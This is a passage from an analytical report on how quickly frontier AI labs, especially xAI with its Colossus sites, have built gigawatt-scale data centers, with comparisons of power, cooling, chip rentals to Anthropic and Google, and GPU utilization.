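| Prometheus | May 2026 | around April 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | about 1 November 2026 |

All five sites fell behind schedule. Colossus 2 took 13 to 15.5 months instead of the planned 12, but it is still the only one to take less than two years. New Carlisle took 2.1 years and Abilene about 2.4. If Prometheus reaches a gigawatt in April 2027, it will have taken five years.

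The order in which the sites reached a gigawatt is less certain than the order of their build times. On these estimates, New Carlisle reached a gigawatt two to twelve weeks before Colossus 2, which would make both Musk and Zuckerberg wrong about having the first gigawatt site. But Epoch AI inferred New Carlisle's March date from how long Amazon's earlier buildings had taken. It expects its dates for the very largest sites to be within three months of the actual dates about 80% of the time, so Colossus 2 could have been first.

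Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle as the largest site by IT power on 6 November 2026, but by the end of the month it had moved Colossus 2 into first place.

New Carlisle ranks only third in computing capacity. Abilene has a fifth less power but a quarter more computing capacity (1,019,000 H100-equivalents versus 818,000) because its Nvidia chips deliver more computing per watt than New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips.

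### Who has had the largest site

In June 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of how fast the largest AI sites were growing. It fitted an exponential trend to the computing capacity of the largest site at each date since August 2024 and found that capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. When the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates to allow for errors, most results were between 2.3 and 5.1 a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

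Epoch AI has since revised several of its estimates. Its current figures give this list of record holders since Colossus 1 went online.

| Record from | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| 14 October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
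| 23 March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 |
| 14 June 2026 | Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

Fairwater Atlanta's one-day lead in June means little because the dates can be off by months. The original list also ranked Meta's Prometheus first in February and May 2026. Its estimate for the site in late May was 760,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI now estimates 419,000 for that date because the tents were not running yet. In April, Epoch AI had already removed five ordinary data centers and another tent from its estimate after an industry expert told it they were not AI buildings.

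xAI therefore held the record for almost ten months with Colossus 1, lost it for nearly a year and regained it with Colossus 2 in June 2026. The first cluster at Colossus 2 never held it. When that cluster was ready in October 2025, with 278,000 H100-equivalents, both New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta were larger.

The revisions hardly affect the trend. The increase from 100,000 in September 2024 to 1,475,000 in late November 2026 is 15-fold in 27 months, still a doubling about every seven months.

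Power has grown more slowly. A September 2026 analysis by Axel Campos and Ben Cottier, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that the record for IT power doubles every ten months. Newer chips account for the difference. If both trends are right, computing per watt at the record sites doubles in just under two years.

Epoch AI looks hardest in the United States and may have overlooked a large site abroad, so some record holders could be missing from its data. The biggest Chinese sites it has studied are much smaller than Colossus 2. It estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. In June, it expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

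### Where xAI gained its time

Counted from land clearing, xAI's Colossus 2 reached first computing 267 days faster than Amazon's New Carlisle site and reached a gigawatt 301 days faster. xAI therefore gained almost nine tenths of its lead before computing began. From first computing to a gigawatt, xAI took 239 days and Amazon took 273, though xAI added about 700 megawatts of IT power in that time and Amazon added about 510.

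The warehouse can account for all of that early lead. It let xAI skip the stage from cleared land to finished roofs, which took Amazon up to 350 days on its first seven buildings.

Once each company had a roofed building, xAI was probably slower than Amazon. xAI took 226 days from buying the warehouse to when its turbines looked connected. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon took a little over 150 days from finished roofs to first operation, and it may have taken only three months if its buildings opened in April 2025. Amazon's first stage was also larger, at 398 megawatts compared with xAI's 239.

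xAI's lead over Abilene kept growing, from 250 days at first computing to 412 at a gigawatt. Crusoe had to put up a new building for every 103 megawatts. xAI expanded in a warehouse it already owned and then in a second one next door, so starting with existing buildings continued to save it time in 2026.

Prometheus is the best comparison for power supply. Its Socrates South plant took almost 15 months from approval to running at 69% of its capacity, whereas xAI's first turbines in Southaven looked connected 79 days after they started to arrive. Both companies bought or rented machines from Solar Turbines, so the type of equipment doesn't explain the gap of about a year. Meta built a permanent plant, which first needed two to five months for state approval. xAI rented turbines on trailers and started them without an air permit.

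New Carlisle shows that a lab can reach a gigawatt in about two years without its own gas plant if the utility can deliver the power. xAI's utility could not deliver it in time. The large grid connection to Colossus 2 came 639 days after land clearing began. If xAI had waited for it, the first cluster would have taken 139 days longer than Amazon's first buildings, despite the warehouse. Colossus 2 could still have reached a gigawatt 134 days faster than New Carlisle, but only if xAI had installed all the chips beforehand and the connection had delivered its full power at once.

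## How quickly a frontier lab can add training compute

Build times are hard to compare when one stage delivers 130 megawatts and another more than 450. Dividing each stage's power by the days it took to build gives a comparable rate in megawatts per day.

### Megawatts per day

The table shows the rates from the company's figures and from Epoch AI's. SpaceX's megawatt figures cover only the GPU servers, while Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment. xAI gave no power figure for the second 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, so the table uses an assumed 130 megawatts, the same as for the first 100,000.

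| Stage | Company's figures | MW per day | Epoch AI's figures | MW per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 GPUs | 130 MW in 122 days | 1.1 | 139 MW in 131 days | 1.1 |
| Colossus 1, second 100,000 GPUs | about 130 MW in 92 days | 1.4 | 139 MW in 168 days | 0.8 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 210 MW in 91 days | 2.3 | 239 MW in 233 days | 1.0 |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 220 MW in 64 days | 3.4 | 251 MW in 169 days | 1.5 |
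| Colossus 2, whole site to 15 June 2026 | none | | 946 MW in 472 days | 2.0 |

The two sets of figures match for the first stage of Colossus 1 because both start near the beginning of construction and end when Musk declared the cluster online. For Colossus 2 they differ by a factor of more than two, entirely because they use different numbers of days. SpaceX's 91 and 64 days add up to 155, but 402 days passed between the first land clearing and the satellite image showing the second cluster ready. SpaceX's count leaves out the other 247 days, when crews did much of the work on cooling, batteries and turbines.

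SpaceX's rates therefore describe only the last part of a build, and a lab that has just bought a warehouse should use Epoch AI's.

Colossus 2 as a whole added power capacity faster than either of its first two clusters because xAI worked on several stages at once. The site gained 456 megawatts in the 70 days between the April and June images, or 6.5 a day. But xAI had started on the cooling for that phase by 13 January, and counting from then gives 3.0 a day. New Carlisle averaged 1.2 megawatts a day, and Abilene 0.9, up to the time each reached a gigawatt of facility power.

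Measuring in megawatts also understates xAI's progress. From the first stage of Colossus 1 to the whole-site figure for Colossus 2, the power added per day roughly doubled, but the computing capacity added per day tripled, from 763 to 2,356 H100-equivalents. Newer chips account for the difference, so any lab that can buy them gets the same benefit.

### What set the pace

At most stages, power or cooling was the last thing to be ready.

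| Stage | Probable limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 GPUs | power | by one count, enough for a quarter to a third of the GPUs in July 2024 |
| Colossus 1, second 100,000 GPUs | getting the GPUs to work together | hardware and turbines probably in place by December, but 200,000 GPUs online only in February |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | power | chillers in place in August 2025, turbines connected by October |
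| Colossus 2, second cluster | cooling, perhaps also money | cooling for less than half of the new GPUs in mid-January 2026 |
| Colossus 2, next phase | power and cooling | many of the GPUs apparently installed by the end of March, power and cooling by June |
| Colossus 2, since July 2026 | buildings | first two buildings apparently full |

The last row is the most tentative. By 30 June xAI had apparently installed all 550,000 GPUs planned for the first two buildings. In mid-June Epoch AI found the roof of a third building only half finished. xAI then installed fewer GPUs from July to September than in the previous three months, as one would expect if it was running out of floor space.

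Permits do not appear in the table because regulators in both states let xAI run temporary turbines without them. Chips were rarely the main limit either, although xAI may have been short of money to buy them in late 2025.

At each stage, xAI used liquid-cooled racks in repeated groups, installed them before the site was finished, and relied on gas turbines, with batteries to steady the power supply. The stages differed mainly in how much power xAI needed and how far from the building xAI had to generate it.

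### What other labs could copy

An empty industrial building is probably the easiest part to copy. Large warehouses are common, though fewer are close to a gas pipeline or a site for turbines. A warehouse saves the most time on the first cluster, because a company that keeps growing eventually has to put up new buildings, as xAI now does. If other builders can match the five months reported for Minihard, a lab may not need an old factory.

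Turbines are harder to get. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas capacity that data center developers plan to build for their own use. That is 100 times what the temporary turbines in Southaven could produce in July 2026. Some of those plants will never be built, but the developers are all competing for turbines from the same few manufacturers. xAI rented its mobile turbines before most of this demand arrived.

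Other labs also can't count on running turbines without a permit, now that the EPA has restated that portable turbines need one. Waiting for a permit would have delayed xAI, but perhaps not by much. The permit for its permanent plant in Southaven took about eight months. If xAI had applied on the day it bought the warehouse, waited that long, and then installed the turbines in 79 days, as it did in 2025, the first cluster would have had power in late January 2026, about three months later than it did.

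A lab's chip supply depends on its relationship with its suppliers. Musk has promised that SpaceX will buy only from Nvidia from now on, according to Fortune (2026), and this may help it get a large share of Nvidia's supply. SpaceX will need that share because its plans could require more than two million of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin GPUs, The Decoder reports. Anthropic reduces its reliance on Nvidia by also using chips designed by Amazon and Google. SpaceX hopes to eventually make its own chips at Terafab, a factory it is planning with Tesla and Intel.

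Few labs have as much money behind them as xAI. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by mid-June. SpaceX reports that its AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, while its satellite internet business earned $4.4 billion. A lab without a profitable sister company has to persuade investors or lenders to fund the whole project, or find a partner to own the site, as OpenAI did at Abilene.

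xAI did less to get local consent than to meet any of the other conditions. It began work in both Memphis and Southaven without first telling residents. Other companies could try the same, but officials and campaigners elsewhere now know to watch for this.

Building so quickly may also have caused engineering problems. Musk replaced several leaders of the data center team in 2026 after "some civil engineering concerns", according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. It is unclear how serious the concerns were or whether haste caused them.

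### Renting a finished cluster

A lab can add compute much faster by renting an existing cluster than by building one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in May 2026. According to Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it had started counting usage at busy times of day more heavily against subscribers' limits.

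On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts, and would get access within the month. Verdict reports that it soon extended the deal to part of Colossus 2. If Anthropic had all 300 megawatts by 1 June, as Epoch AI assumes, it gained over 11 megawatts a day after the announcement, more than three times the rate of xAI's 64-day cluster. The true rate is lower because the companies had to negotiate first, and neither has said for how long.

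Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over the full term. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing, as quoted in Willison (2026).

Anthropic's deal covers about 325,000 GPUs, so it pays around $3,850 a month for each. According to Bavto, Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October, or about $8,360 each. Anthropic pays less per GPU at least partly because most of its GPUs are the older H100s and H200s at Colossus 1.

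SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, says the company recovers its capital in less than a year, but Bavto notes that he did not say which costs he included. At Epoch AI's prices, Google's GPUs would have cost about $9 billion, or just under ten months of rent, and Anthropic's about $20 billion, or more than 16 months. These figures exclude electricity and staff. Johnsen's claim is plausible for the Google contract but not for Anthropic's original one.

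Anthropic has since ordered more. Its SpaceX contract is worth up to $84.5 billion, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, as reported by Reuters and relayed by 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). In November the New York Times reported that Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once all of its capacity arrived in December, according to Faisal's *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026). At that rate, payments from January 2027 to May 2029 alone would total about $90 billion, more than the contract's stated maximum. Anthropic may have enlarged the order again after September, or the monthly figure may be slightly high.

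The short notice period is a serious risk for Anthropic. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) reports that Musk said of the computing, "we might need it back at some point". Every stage at both Colossus sites took more than 90 days from first visible work to a running cluster. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic could not build a replacement in time and would have to rent elsewhere or rely on its other suppliers.

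Companies that can't afford a site like Colossus can also rent compute. Reflection AI, a startup still training its models, rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX and has received an $800 million investment from Nvidia, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

### One lab's gain and the world's

When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, it gained 276,000 H100-equivalents and xAI lost the same amount, so the world's total did not change. An estimate of how fast AI companies add compute should therefore count Colossus 1 in 2024 and 2025, but not again in 2026.

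The same applies to part of the growth at Colossus 2. Between early April and mid-June 2026, the total capacity of the two Colossus sites grew by two thirds, from about 832,000 to 1,388,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's share was about 516,000, assuming that its GPUs at Colossus 2 were newer Blackwell chips, such as the GB200 and GB300. That left about 872,000 for xAI and its other users, so xAI's own share stayed almost the same.

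Outside customers could be using most of the capacity by the end of 2026. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would be renting about 550,000 GPUs if the additional ones cost what Google pays per GPU, or about 800,000 at the original average price. With Google's 110,000, outside customers would be using 46 to 64% of the roughly 1.4 million GPUs Musk planned to have at the two sites by then.

Rental deals can still add compute indirectly, because the income helps pay for the next building. They can also make use of idle chips. SpaceX describes the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity, and xAI seems to have had trouble keeping its GPUs in use.

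### How much of it did useful training

The usual measure of how well a company uses its chips is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. It compares the calculations that a model strictly needs with the most its GPUs could do in theory:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak operations per second for each GPU)

A token is a word or part of a word. MFU never gets close to 100% because GPUs spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Crashes lower it too, since the cluster has to repeat the work it did after its last checkpoint. A cluster with a low MFU can still use a lot of electricity, so MFU is different from the share of power capacity that large sites use, which Epoch AI says is 60 to 80% on average.

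xAI's MFU was about 11% across some 500,000 GPUs, according to a person who saw an internal memo and spoke to The Information. A researcher at a rival lab called that "appallingly low", but said most competitors found it hard to get above 40%. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, and says xAI was aiming for 50%. At 11%, 500,000 GPUs do as much work as about 140,000 of the same GPUs at 40%.

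The 11% MFU covers only a few weeks, and the reports leave some doubt about how xAI calculated it. Modern GPUs have several peak speeds, depending on the numerical precision used, and measuring against a higher peak gives a lower MFU. The average may also include GPUs that were not running. The two sites had roughly 500,000 GPUs installed by the end of March 2026, and perhaps 100,000 were still waiting for power or cooling. Excluding those 100,000 would raise the MFU only to about 14%.

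Part of the problem was getting different clusters to work together. Ludlow's sources say SpaceX planned to train its best models across three campuses, but connections between Colossus 1 and the other two were too slow. The sources also mention aging network equipment, which is a more likely cause than distance alone. Those campuses are more than 10 miles from Colossus 1, but light crosses ten miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites to share training jobs across state lines.

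The other obstacle was the mix of chips. A GB200 computes about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so if both get the same amount of work, the GB200 spends 60% of the time waiting for the H100. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but this complicates the training software. xAI had a mixture partly because it expanded Colossus 1 in stages with whatever chips were current.

xAI had already trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1, so the claim in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* that the site "couldn't be used to train Grok" goes too far. Ludlow's sources make the narrower claim that Colossus 1 was hard to combine with newer sites.

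| Model | Released | Where xAI trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Colossus 1, possibly using only the first 100,000 GPUs |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Colossus 1, after the doubling |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | not disclosed |
| Grok 5 | not yet released in early November 2026 | Colossus 2, in training by May 2026 |

xAI released Grok 3, which it trained on Colossus 1, only 344 days after Musk's video call with the Greater Memphis Chamber. At the time of the call, xAI did not yet have a building. xAI said Grok 4 used about as much computing as Grok 3 for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. xAI therefore seems to have used much of the computing added by the second 100,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback on its answers.

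Colossus 2 has produced fewer visible results so far. Grok 5 was still unreleased 20 months after xAI bought the warehouse and a year after the first cluster there was probably ready. xAI may have used the site for smaller models in the meantime, and a difficult model can take longer for reasons unrelated to construction. Still, getting chips running quickly doesn't guarantee that a lab will soon have a better model.

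### Do bigger clusters take longer?

Before Colossus 2 was running, Epoch AI argued that growth in AI compute would soon slow down because bigger projects take longer. Its argument starts from the idea that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because they don't know whether it will be worth the cost. They are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide whether to fund the next one.

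The length of each round depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project to releasing the model. Epoch AI estimates that renting a small number of GPUs takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data center for them takes one to two years. A site of a gigawatt or more takes one to three years. Beyond that scale, chip factories become the limit, and a new one takes four to five years to build.

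Epoch AI's best guess is that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, though it mentions eight months elsewhere in the same essay. If recent growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With longer lead times, this would happen around 2035. The forecast covers a lab's total compute. Epoch AI expects that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs devote more of their chips to them.

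The table compares its construction estimates with actual builds. The times run from the first visible work.

| Build | Epoch AI's estimate | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 GPUs | 1 to 2 years | 0.4 years |
| Colossus 2, 1 GW | 1 to 3 years | 1.1 to 1.3 years |
| New Carlisle, 1 GW | 1 to 3 years | 2.1 years |
| Stargate Abilene, 1 GW | 1 to 3 years | 2.4 years |
| Prometheus, 1 GW | 1 to 3 years | about 5 years, if it gets there in April 2027 |

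All the gigawatt sites except Prometheus fall within the estimated range, and Prometheus looks slower than it was because of its early start date. Colossus 1 was built much faster than expected, and Epoch AI cites it as evidence that companies can shorten lead times.

But xAI's own builds also took longer as they grew. Colossus 2 had about 11 times as much computing capacity in mid-June 2026 as Colossus 1 had in September 2024, and took 341 days longer to build to that point. That is about 11 months of extra build time for every tenfold increase in capacity, very close to Epoch AI's best guess. Comparing only the first cluster at each site gives between seven and eight months. Two builds by one company can't establish a general rule, but xAI looks less like an exception than its 122-day record suggests, because its build times started much shorter but then grew about as fast as Epoch AI expected.

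The argument is weaker where it assumes that investors will wait for results. xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 less than three weeks after releasing Grok 3, too soon to know how much money the model would make. It also started each stage before finishing the last. When projects overlap, longer lead times delay the first results but don't necessarily slow growth afterward. The computing capacity of the largest known site has continued to double about every seven months.

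Rental contracts weaken the argument further. An owner that rents out its GPUs earns money as soon as they work, without waiting for a successful model. Gerut reports that SpaceX's AI business, helped by those contracts, had $7.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than Starlink. Investors now get a much earlier signal that building more is worthwhile, although that signal depends on customers such as Anthropic continuing to pay.

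### The case for faster builds

xAI has become better at the parts of the job it repeats, and its crews now install racks faster than they did in 2024. It also has much more money coming in and can work on several buildings at the same time. Future sites could gain from starting permit applications and grid requests earlier than xAI did. Epoch AI adds that robots might eventually speed up construction and AI systems might improve the designs, but calls this very speculative.

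In August, Musk forecast that SpaceX would have up to 10 gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). To reach 10 gigawatts from 1.7 at the end of September 2026, xAI would have to add about 18 megawatts a day, compared with an average of 3 megawatts a day over the previous year.

In principle, xAI could get there by building six times as much at once, without speeding up construction at any single site. But each site would still need its own power. With networking and cooling, 10 gigawatts of computing would need 13 to 15 gigawatts of electricity at full load, at least seven times what all 69 temporary turbines in Southaven could produce.
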